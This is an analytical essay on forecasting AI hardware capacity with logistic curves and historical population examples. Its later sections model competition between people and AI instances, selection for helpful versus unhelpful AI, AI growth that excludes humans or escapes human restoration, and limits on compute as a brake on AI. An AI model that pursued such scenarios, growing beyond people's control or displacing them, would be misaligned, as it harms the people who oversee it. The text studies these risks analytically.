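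Another of their examples simulates an infection in a population with two groups, one much larger than the other. Two sets of assumptions about the groups give the same number of cases for 18 days and then very different numbers. Demand for AI has a similar structure, because programmers adopted coding agents early and their behaviour may be a poor guide to how many agents hospitals or builders will want.

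Sandberg and colleagues also tested how well a forecaster could recover a known ceiling. They took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, sampled five noisy points before the inflection, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Much of this apparent accuracy must have come from considering only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, because the typical noise was larger than any of the first three values.

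Logistic fits made before the inflection tend to err by placing it close to the present and the ceiling at roughly twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 forecast, based partly on a logistic model, of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By the time they wrote in 2021, the count was at least ten times as high. Crozier found in *Forecasting s-curves is hard* that the problem remains even when the data come from an S-curve with added noise. The best fit matched the true curve only once the data had started to level off.

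### The cost of freezing K

Even an exact estimate of today's carrying capacity, K, becomes outdated as K grows. If K grows 2.5-fold a year, a forecast that holds it constant sets the limit too low by a factor of 2.5 after one year, 6.3 after two and 15.6 after three. About 25 million H100-equivalents were in service in mid-2026. With K held constant, the limit would still be 25 million in mid-2029, but at this rate of growth it would be about 390 million.

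An error in K matters more when the available capacity is fuller. Populations A and B are still nearly the same size after six years despite a tenfold difference in K, because both are far below their ceilings. AI instances fill new hardware within minutes, so as long as there is enough demand, nearly the whole error in K becomes an error in N. A logistic curve fitted to the number of AI instances is therefore a forecast of how much hardware companies will build, but it uses no information about construction.

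### The American population

Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1920 by fitting a logistic curve to US census counts from 1790 to 1910. The curve had a ceiling of 197.27 million people. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared the curve with the next three censuses and extended it to 2100. The table adds later population figures from FRED's *Population, Total for United States* (2025) and the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census by Decade*.

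| Year | Forecast (millions) | Actual (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | 1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.4 | 3.7% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 205.1 | −18% |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 331.4 | −43% |

The forecast was excellent for two decades and good for a third. The population then passed the supposed ceiling in 1967 and kept growing.

More data made the estimate of the population ceiling worse. After the 1940 census, Pearl and colleagues fitted a new curve to all 16 counts and lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The new curve fitted the past better, with a typical error of 0.9 million instead of 1.4 million. But the Depression had temporarily reduced births and immigration in the 1930s, and in the new curve this slowdown appeared as growth nearing its limit. For 1950, the old curve predicted 148.7 million people and the new one 143.8 million, while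 the census counted about 151 million.

Pearl and colleagues had always said that a population would stay on its curve only without serious change in the economic, social or natural conditions under which it had grown. This condition is reasonable, but forecasters usually find out only afterwards whether it held. In this case it did not hold, because of the baby boom and later immigration.

The same technique would go wrong much faster with computing hardware. Pearl and Reed's curve passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910, and three evenly spaced points are enough to determine a logistic curve. Suppose the stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents, is 6.7 million at the end of 2024, then 20, 53, 137 and 345 million at the end of the next four years. These are the figures from the earlier projection in which additions grow 2.5-fold every year, so the stock has no ceiling at all.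 Curves drawn through three year-ends find one anyway:

| Year-ends used | Fitted ceiling (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 2024, 2025, 2026 | 220 million |
| 2025, 2026, 2027 | 1.4 billion |
| 2026, 2027, 2028 | 8.7 billion |

The fitted curves have a ceiling because the stock's percentage growth gradually falls towards that of additions, and in the logistic equation falling percentage growth means that a limit is near. The curve fitted to the first three year-ends forecasts 169 million for 2028, about half the projected stock. A forecaster can run the same check on past data by refitting the curve as each year is added. If each new year of data raises the fitted ceiling sixfold, the fit gives almost no information about where growth will stop.

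### Letting the ceiling rise

*Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* reports that Pearl and Reed themselves suggested that a human population might follow a series of logistic curves, moving to a higher one well before it reached the previous ceiling. No plateau would then appear between successive curves.

*Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel, 1996) explains why single logistic curves suit most animals better than people. Most animals live in a niche of constant size, whereas people keep inventing ways to enlarge theirs. The paper therefore models human populations as sums of logistic curves. For England, it finds a medieval ceiling of 5 million and a second curve that added 48 million, with its midpoint in 1892. For Japan, the earlier ceiling was 33 million, and a second curve added 103 million,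 with its midpoint in 1950. The second Japanese curve followed the country's adoption of Western technology from the 1860s.

Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, put the change into the ceiling itself. N follows the logistic equation, but K rises along its own S-curve, which can be written as

K(t) = K₁ + K₂/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₂)))

K₁ is the old ceiling, K₂ is the amount that new technology eventually adds, *a* sets how fast the technology spreads, and t₂ is the date when half of that amount has been added. Meyer and Ausubel applied their model to England and Japan, with one change of limit in each, and concluded that both appeared to support it.

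A good fit to the past doesn't make K₂ easier to forecast. Suppose the ceiling in the running example rises from 1,000 to 10,000, with a = 0.5 and half the increase in place by year 30. By year 15 the ceiling has risen by only 5. The population is about 950, and its growth looks like a logistic curve close to its final level, yet by year 40 the ceiling is 9,940. Only someone who knew about the coming technology could have forecast the increase.

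In 1996, Marchetti and colleagues fitted two logistic curves to each of the populations of England and Japan, which implied final populations of 53 million and 136 million. England's population has since passed 53 million, while Japan's peaked at about 128 million around 2010 and is now shrinking. They also fitted four overlapping curves to the United States, which gave a ceiling of about 390 million around 2100. They called this exercise "acrobatic" and acknowledged that other combinations of curves fitted equally well.

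In Meyer and Ausubel's model, the carrying capacity K depends on the date and not on the population N, so even a good fit can't show whether a population raised its own limit. Solar power is closer to computing, because its growth helps to raise its own limit. Each doubling of the number of panels ever made has cut their price by roughly a fifth, and cheaper panels are worth installing in more places. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed future yearly installations levelling off, but they kept rising, from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to around 600 gigawatts in 2024.

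Scott Alexander lists these forecasts among premature S-curves in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The agency's main scenarios assumed only policies that governments had adopted or announced, so they were not simple predictions. But anyone who used them to plan for the power grid still got numbers that were far too low.

### Forecasts of infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot made the opposite mistake. They fitted world population with a formula in which t is the year:

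N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, when the predicted population becomes infinite. This growth corresponds to a returns exponent φ of about 2 in the building equation, so doubling the population roughly quadruples the number of people added each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
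| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

The formula's population estimate was still slightly too low after 30 years, which made it look cautious. Ten years later it was too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population. On the predicted date, there were about 8.3 billion people.

Johansen and Sornette fitted a later singularity to population data up to 1998. Their simplest formula gave a date of 2078, and a more complicated one, with oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, gave 2052, plus or minus ten years. They knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They argued that friction and the finite size of the Earth round off a singularity before it arrives, and that 80 years was a short lead time compared with 2,000 years of data.

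That explanation makes the forecast hard to disprove, because the explanation fits both faster and slower growth. A related formula for the Dow Jones share index was easier to check. It put the index between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018 to 2020, but the index never closed above 31,000 in those years.

In *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) date the change in human population growth more precisely. They compared the population in each year from 1800 to 2023 with its growth rate. Until the end of the 1940s, the growth rate rose as the population grew. After a transition in the 1950s, it fell steadily from 1962 as the population continued to grow. The change came later in the poorest regions, where birth rates were highest.

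A straight line through the data since 1962 reaches zero growth at 11.7 to 12.4 billion people, some time between 2067 and 2076. Bradshaw and colleagues also give 2.5 billion as a sustainable population, which was the population when growth in the first phase was fastest.

The lower figure is doubtful as an estimate of K. Growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children as incomes, schooling and access to contraception improved, while food production per person went up. Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that humanity depends on fossil fuels and is running down natural resources. They may well be right, but we can't use the date when birth rates fell to estimate how many people the Earth could support without those resources.

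The link from capacity to population therefore broke when people stopped using extra food to raise larger families. The equivalent for AI would be a fall in demand for additional instances, or investors no longer putting higher revenue into more hardware. A formula fitted to years when the whole feedback loop worked cannot predict either change.

### The dispute over METR's task lengths

A 2026 dispute about what AI systems can do, rather than how many can run, showed how quickly a fitted ceiling can fail. The evaluator METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a human professional needs for software tasks that the AI completes half the time. METR's 2025 study found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

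*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 managed tasks of roughly two hours or less. The fit therefore implied that AI would level off at tasks of around four hours or less. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

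The choice of scale explains much of the disagreement. METR worked with logarithms, so a 10% error counted equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the task lengths themselves. A 10% error is 12 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon, but only 24 seconds for GPT-4, whose horizon is about four minutes. Squaring makes the larger error count 900 times as much, so their result depended almost entirely on a few recent models.

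On this measure the logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR had minimised a different kind of error. They also tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, because there were too few models to hold any back for testing.

Ge and colleagues' second approach treats an AI's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step. They estimate the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. The resulting projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, so results available in February could do little to decide between them. They also prove that a product of S-curves levels off after its last inflection, assuming no new curve begins, but they say another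 breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep growth going.

Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a firmer claim in its title, that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, but its abstract repeats the original aim.

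New models overtook the fitted curve almost immediately. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), on the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. METR's central estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was more than ten hours. The margin of error was very wide because METR had few tasks that long, but the estimate was well above the implied ceiling.

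Scott Alexander puts the paper at the top of his list of premature S-curves on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential ends, but objects to assuming that it ends when somebody happens to analyse it. He prefers to model what drives the trend. When nobody understands the trend, he suggests assuming that it will continue for about as long as it already has.

Under Alexander's rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + x) of lasting at least x more. If the task-length trend began in 2019, it has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. With a doubling every seven months, task length would grow about 11-fold in two more years and about 4,100-fold in seven. The rule therefore gives a very wide range of ceilings, which seems right for someone with no other information. But forecasters know a good deal about chips, electricity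 and money, and they should use that knowledge instead of the rule when forecasting hardware.

The failed forecast also doesn't prove Alexander's critics wrong about everything. Ge and colleagues were right that a small dataset can be consistent with several very different futures. Their own curve turned out to be a good example of this, but it was much weaker as evidence that a plateau was near.

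In October, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined the measure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty for AI rose with human completion time for most task lengths, but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

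Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, whose last point is Claude Mythos in May 2026. But their result makes a bend in the chart harder to interpret, because a change in how task difficulty relates to human completion time could produce one even if AI progress continued at the same pace. If anything, the result suggests that the chart overstated progress while AI systems were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range. That would make the later growth more impressive, since each doubling was harder.

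The number of chips in service doesn't have this problem of scale, because twice as many identical chips can run twice as many copies of the same model. METR's measure depends on training methods and data as well as compute. The dispute is therefore evidence that ceilings are hard to estimate, but not that growing hardware capacity caused this forecast to fail.

### Choosing a ceiling for a forecast

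Before fixing K, a forecaster can work out how long it will remain accurate. If K grows by a factor of G each year, a frozen value is wrong by a factor of F after ln(F)/ln(G) years:

| Growth of K | Wrong by 10% after | Wrong by a factor of 2 after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 10 years | 70 years |
| 20% a year | 6 months | 3.8 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 5 weeks | 9 months |

How fast the limit grows matters more than what kind of population is growing. Pearl and Reed's forecast worked for 30 years partly because capacity in the United States changed slowly, over decades. AI hardware has recently grown so fast that a two-year forecast with a fixed K is wrong even if the logistic equation is otherwise right.

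For longer forecasts, K needs its own model, based on information about construction instead of past values of N. Data centres under construction and signed chip orders say a good deal about the next year or two. After that, the forecast depends on assumptions about investment, prices and supply, which a forecaster can at least state openly. The next table starts from 25 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and additions of 24 million over the following year, and ignores retirements:

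| Assumption about yearly additions | Installed compute in mid-2029 |
|---|---|
| They stay at 24 million | 97 million |
| They grow 30% a year, as they would if spending stayed flat and chips kept improving | 121 million |
| Installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 391 million |

Even the lowest figure is almost four times the frozen value. To have 25 million in 2029, companies would have to stop adding to the stock almost immediately.

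A ceiling is more credible when somebody can name an input that will run out and that more money can't expand or replace within the forecast period. Rising prices alone don't prove that an input is limited in this way, because they often lead to more supply a year or two later, as happened with AI chip packaging after 2023. Several years of high prices with almost no increase in output and no workable substitute would be better evidence.

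In 2026 the wait for grid connections comes closest to such a limit, but developers are still getting around it with their own generators. If electricity did become the limiting input, a forecaster could calculate K from the available power and the efficiency of the chips, which would be far more reliable than estimating it from the growth curve.

Money could also run out. Outside investors pay for most new hardware, so K could stop growing while factories and power stations still had room to expand. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and stopped at around 3,500 kilometres an hour, partly because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. A forecaster who looks only for physical limits would miss this one.

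Forecasters should give several ceilings and state what would have to be true for each, because many curves fit the data almost as well as the best one. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that the brake on growth strengthens early. They also describe a method by the forecaster Theodore Modis, who fits the curve several times with different weights on recent data and keeps the highest ceiling. This corrects for the usual bias toward low ceilings but can't reveal a limit that has not yet affected growth.

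If growth seems to have levelled off, the forecaster should check whether new computing capacity is under construction, because a construction delay can cause a temporary plateau.

A fixed K is adequate when the limit can barely change during the forecast period. Bacteria in a sealed flask have a fixed supply of food, so the logistic equation can describe their growth well until they use up the food or change the conditions in the flask. A company that rents 100,000 chips on a one-year contract, with no more available, also has a nearly fixed capacity for the year. An operator planning next week's workload can treat even the world's supply of AI chips as constant, because growth of 2.5-fold a year adds less than 2% in a week.

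## What does a growing capacity imply for AI displacing people?

If AI systems and people need some of the same things, such as electricity, land or paid work, then a forecast of AI's carrying capacity is partly a forecast about people. Ecologists describe such rivalry with the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. Each population follows a logistic equation with an extra term for the places that the other population takes up. For people (H) and AI instances (A), the equations are

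dN_H/dt = r_H × N_H × [1 − (N_H + αN_A)/K_H]

dN_A/dt = r_A × N_A × [1 − (N_A + βN_H)/K_A]

K_H is the number of people the world could support without AI, and K_A is the number of AI instances the hardware can run. Each instance takes up the room of α people, and each person takes up the room of β instances. LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation* explains that a coefficient of 2 means each member of the other species competes as strongly as two members of one's own.

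### The conditions for coexistence

Two populations can coexist if each could recover from very low numbers while the other filled its own capacity. Suppose AI has filled its hardware, so that N_A = K_A, and only a few people remain. The bracket in the first equation is then close to 1 − αK_A/K_H, so the number of people rises only if K_H is greater than αK_A. By the same argument, a few instances can multiply in a world full of people only if K_A is greater than βK_H. This gives four outcomes:

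| | K_A > βK_H | K_A < βK_H |
|---|---|---|
| K_H > αK_A | Both persist | People exclude AI |
| K_H < αK_A | AI excludes people | Starting numbers decide |

Neither condition contains r_H or r_A, so the outcome doesn't depend on how quickly AI can copy itself.

*Direct competition and mutualism*, an online textbook chapter, says in summary that two species coexist when each affects itself more than it affects the other. LibreTexts calls this popular rule wrong and attributes the confusion to the carrying capacities. The rule works for the chapter's own coefficients, which already include the capacities, but fails for α and β. AI would exclude people if K_A were more than 100 times K_H, even if an AI instance did people only a hundredth of the harm that another person does.

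### A date that depends on α

Now let K_A grow at the rate g while everything else stays fixed. Coexistence fails when αK_A × e^(gt) reaches K_H, and taking logarithms gives the date:

t = ln(K_H/(αK_A))/g

Here K_A is the starting capacity. If there are 25 million H100-equivalents, 40% of them run models, and each instance uses half an H100-equivalent, then K_A is 20 million instances. Suppose the world could support 10 billion people.

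| α | Years until coexistence fails, if K_A grows 2.6-fold a year | Same, if K_A grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 11.3 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 13.7 | 72 |
| 0 or negative | never | never |

Nobody has measured α. Its sign determines whether there is a date at all, while a tenfold error in its size would move the date by only 2.4 years at the 2026 growth rate.

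The lower rows also depend on hardware growing for long enough. With α at 0.001, AI would need 10 trillion instances to exclude people. At today's efficiency, those instances would use about 200 times as much energy as humanity does. If K_A levels off below K_H/α, coexistence never fails.

Energy use gives one rough estimate of α. An instance draws about 0.4 kilowatts, while humanity uses about 2.4 kilowatts per person, counting all fuels. If energy were the only shared resource and its supply were fixed, α would be about one sixth and coexistence would fail in a little over eight years. But by then AI would be using more energy than humanity uses today, which would require many new power stations. Electricity from new stations takes nothing from people unless the stations use up fuel, land or materials that people need. If nine tenths of AI's energy came from new stations that took nothing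 from people, α would fall to about one sixtieth.

An energy estimate also leaves out losses that don't involve a shared resource. People whose work AI can do more cheaply could lose the income that pays for their food and housing, no matter how much food and housing the world produces. Horses similarly lost their feed and shelter when tractors replaced them.

The date does not mark extinction either. If people's intrinsic growth rate is 2% a year, their number halves about 3.7 years after coexistence fails. By then the equation gives a decline of about 69% a year, which would require mass death, not just fewer births. That is a good reason not to trust the equation so far out. Lecture slides from UNBC, a Canadian university, list constant coefficients and constant capacities among the model's assumptions. *New Approach to Modeling Symbiosis in Biological and Social Systems* (2014) states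 that equations of this type suit interactions that change the other species' capacity only slightly, but at the date in the table, the effect of AI is as large as K_H itself.

### If AI adds to what people can use

AI that improved harvests or medicine could raise the number of people the world supports, which would make α negative. β could be negative too, since people build the hardware. The competition equations then describe mutualism. If each instance adds a places for people and each person adds b places for instances, the human population levels off at

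N_H = (K_H + aK_A)/(1 − ab)

The product ab acts like the feedback coefficient c, so both populations grow without limit when ab is 1 or above. The ecologist Robert May called this "an orgy of mutual benefaction". *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions* (2013) describes May's alternative, a logistic model with an added benefit term.

### Would selection favour AI that helps people?

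The sign of α depends on how AI systems behave, and in Lo and Zhao's model that behaviour evolves. An instance either uses all its resources to finance more instances or gives up a fraction c of them to provide a service to people. Helping is a disadvantage in normal times. It can still be an advantage overall because the instances of one lineage, such as a model family, share weights and infrastructure and can all fail together. People restore some of them afterwards, and if they favour instances that helped, helping acts as insurance against such failures.

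When people offer no other reward, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour (or 0 or 1, if the result falls outside that range):

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

- p: the chance of a shared failure in one AI generation, meaning one cycle of training and deployment
- s: the chance that people restore an instance that helped (for one that didn't, it is 1 − s)
- h: the lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by the help that people give each instance they restore

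If people can give only a fixed amount of help, a larger AI population leaves less for each instance, so h rises. Take p = 5%, c = 10% and s = 98%, and suppose that a lineage can restore half its instances alone and that people have enough help for a million:

| AI instances | Favoured share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 48% |
| 300,000 | 33% |
| 500,000 | 23% |
| 970,000 | 0% |

The human population can start to shrink well before the helpful share of AI behaviour reaches zero. If an unhelpful instance does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, the population eventually shrinks unless at least a third of AI behaviour is helpful. In this example, the share falls to a third at about 300,000 instances.

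Adding a hardware ceiling, K, to the model changes the result. If K stopped at 250,000 instances, selection would keep favouring enough helpful behaviour. If K grew 2.6-fold a year, a population of 10,000 would pass 300,000 in about three and a half years.

There are two reasons to doubt that dilution would work this quickly. First, a software patch can repair every copy of a model at once, so that kind of help doesn't run short as the population grows. Lo and Zhao make this assumption elsewhere in the paper. Second, selection is slow. In their simulations of what happens after people give up control, AI behaviour typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach the favoured share, which is 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. Developers can change a model's behaviour in a single training run, so their decisions probably matter much more than selection over the next decade.

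### Which results need AI to grow without people?

The worst outcomes in the model require AI to recover from failures and keep growing with no human help:

| Result | Must AI be able to grow without people? |
|---|---|
| Selection favours some helpful behaviour | No |
| A growing AI population removes it for a time | No, but AI must be able to restore itself to some extent |
| A growing AI population removes it for good | Yes |
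| The human population falls towards zero | Yes, and faster than people multiply |

If AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, people restore fewer AI instances, each failure cuts the AI population more deeply, and AI does less harm to people.

When AI can grow alone and human help depends on the number of people, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and in 52% of them people secured enough helpful behaviour within ten human generations. Of the two runs they show, the one that ended well had five shared failures in the first human generation, and the one that ended badly had only one. The failures held back AI growth and gave people time to multiply and offer more help. Slower hardware construction should have a similar effect.

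Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they assume AI's effect on human population growth instead of deriving it from an economic model, that real AI instances may coordinate while the ones in their model act independently, and that the parameters are hard to estimate. In 400,000 random draws of parameter values from ranges they chose for illustration, selection favoured enough helpful behaviour in only 2.4% of cases, or 36% when people also rewarded helpful instances in normal times. They warn against reading either number as a probability.

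Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, starts from the premise that people and AI benefit each other. AI needs people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and people use AI for memory, prediction and physical work. Chakraborty simulated this exchange from 1,225 starting points, of which 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination, and the rest to little benefit for either side. The starting level of AI development affected the outcome more than the starting level of governance. Removing governance cut an index of coexistence from 0.99 to 0.32, and too much governance cut it to 0.35.

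These simulations are illustrative, and Chakraborty did not fit them to data. In the equations, governance damps conflict, so its stabilising effect is partly built in. They also keep AI development from growing without limit, which leaves out the effect of a rising carrying capacity.

### Who controls the limit today?

Investors decide whether to pay for hardware, officials grant or refuse permits, utilities connect data centers to the grid, and governments decide which countries may buy the chips. These groups have different interests, and the people who stand to lose most from AI may own none of it.

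Control over construction also takes effect after a delay. If governments decide to stop when two years' worth of growth is already on order, and they let builders finish it, K_A still grows 6.8-fold. To keep αK_A below K_H, they would have to decide while αK_A was under 15% of K_H, when the competition equations still allow 85% as many people as without AI. Cutting the power to data centres would work within hours, but it would also stop every service that depended on them.

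### How growing compute weakens an agreement

Rival countries might agree to restrain AI together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a leader and a follower six months behind stop making their AI more capable but keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. The longer the follower waits before secretly resuming research, the more hardware it has, so it catches up faster once it starts and leaves the leader less time to respond.

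Inspectors find a secret programme at random, on average m times a month. Inspections deter cheating only if m is at least 0.383/w, where w is the catch-up time in months and 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

Each country gains enough from the pause to pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, so the agreement can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would end at month 10.9.

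The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. If the model used the much higher catastrophe risks of the scenario it is based on, the leader would at first rather wait than restart a dangerous race. Its threat to respond would therefore not be credible at first, and the agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The rate of compute growth is also an assumption, and doubling every six months is faster than the world's installed compute has grown recently. For two equally advanced countries, Gan's formula has the agreement ending at month 12.4 if a twelve-month lead is decisive. If compute instead grows 2.6-fold a year, the formula gives month 16.6. Gan notes that restraint can change the incentive to invest, so a long pause might slow construction and make the agreement last longer.

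An agreement that also covered hardware would remove the problem. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time shrinks during a pause only because compute grows, so two countries that stopped adding chips would keep at least the original twelve months. Restricting only the follower's hardware does much less. Halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.3, because the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas.

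### Would people use the brake?

The case for hardware as a lasting brake is mostly physical. Data centres are hard to hide, very few companies make the chips and their memory, and K would eventually fall if owners stopped replacing worn-out chips. A limit on hardware also doesn't require anyone to judge which AI systems are well behaved. Lo and Zhao show that when people misjudge AI systems, harsh penalties can favour those that merely appear helpful. In one of their examples, penalties work only if they cut a suspect system's growth by between 12% and 56%. A general cap on hardware avoids this problem but gives no system a reason to behave better.

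The opposing argument is that people will become too dependent on AI to slow its growth. AI revenue is only about 0.15% of the world economy, so giving it up in 2026 would mainly hurt investors. If it reached the roughly 4% that data-centre owners need by 2030, giving it up would also hurt the pension funds holding the debt and the governments collecting the taxes.

The United States has already loosened a hardware restriction in return for revenue. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, at considerable cost to Nvidia. In August 2025 it agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in exchange for 15% of the proceeds.

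People can also lose the ability to manage without AI. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that staying independent reduces people's reproduction by 30% but protects them when AI fails. The share of people who stay independent settles at the chance of a failure in each human generation divided by that reduction. If the chance is 10%, a third stay independent. People can then impose only a third of the strongest possible penalty on AI, which in this example is too little to make helping worthwhile for AI. More reliable AI would weaken people's control further. Natural selection among people is far too slow to matter here, but within a few years a company can lose the staff who know how to work without AI.

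In 2026 people can still slow the growth of computing capacity, and local opposition has stopped some data centre projects. The danger is that the difficulty of slowing it grows faster than the evidence of harm. Legislators could limit installed compute before much revenue depends on exceeding the limit, though they could also repeal it later.
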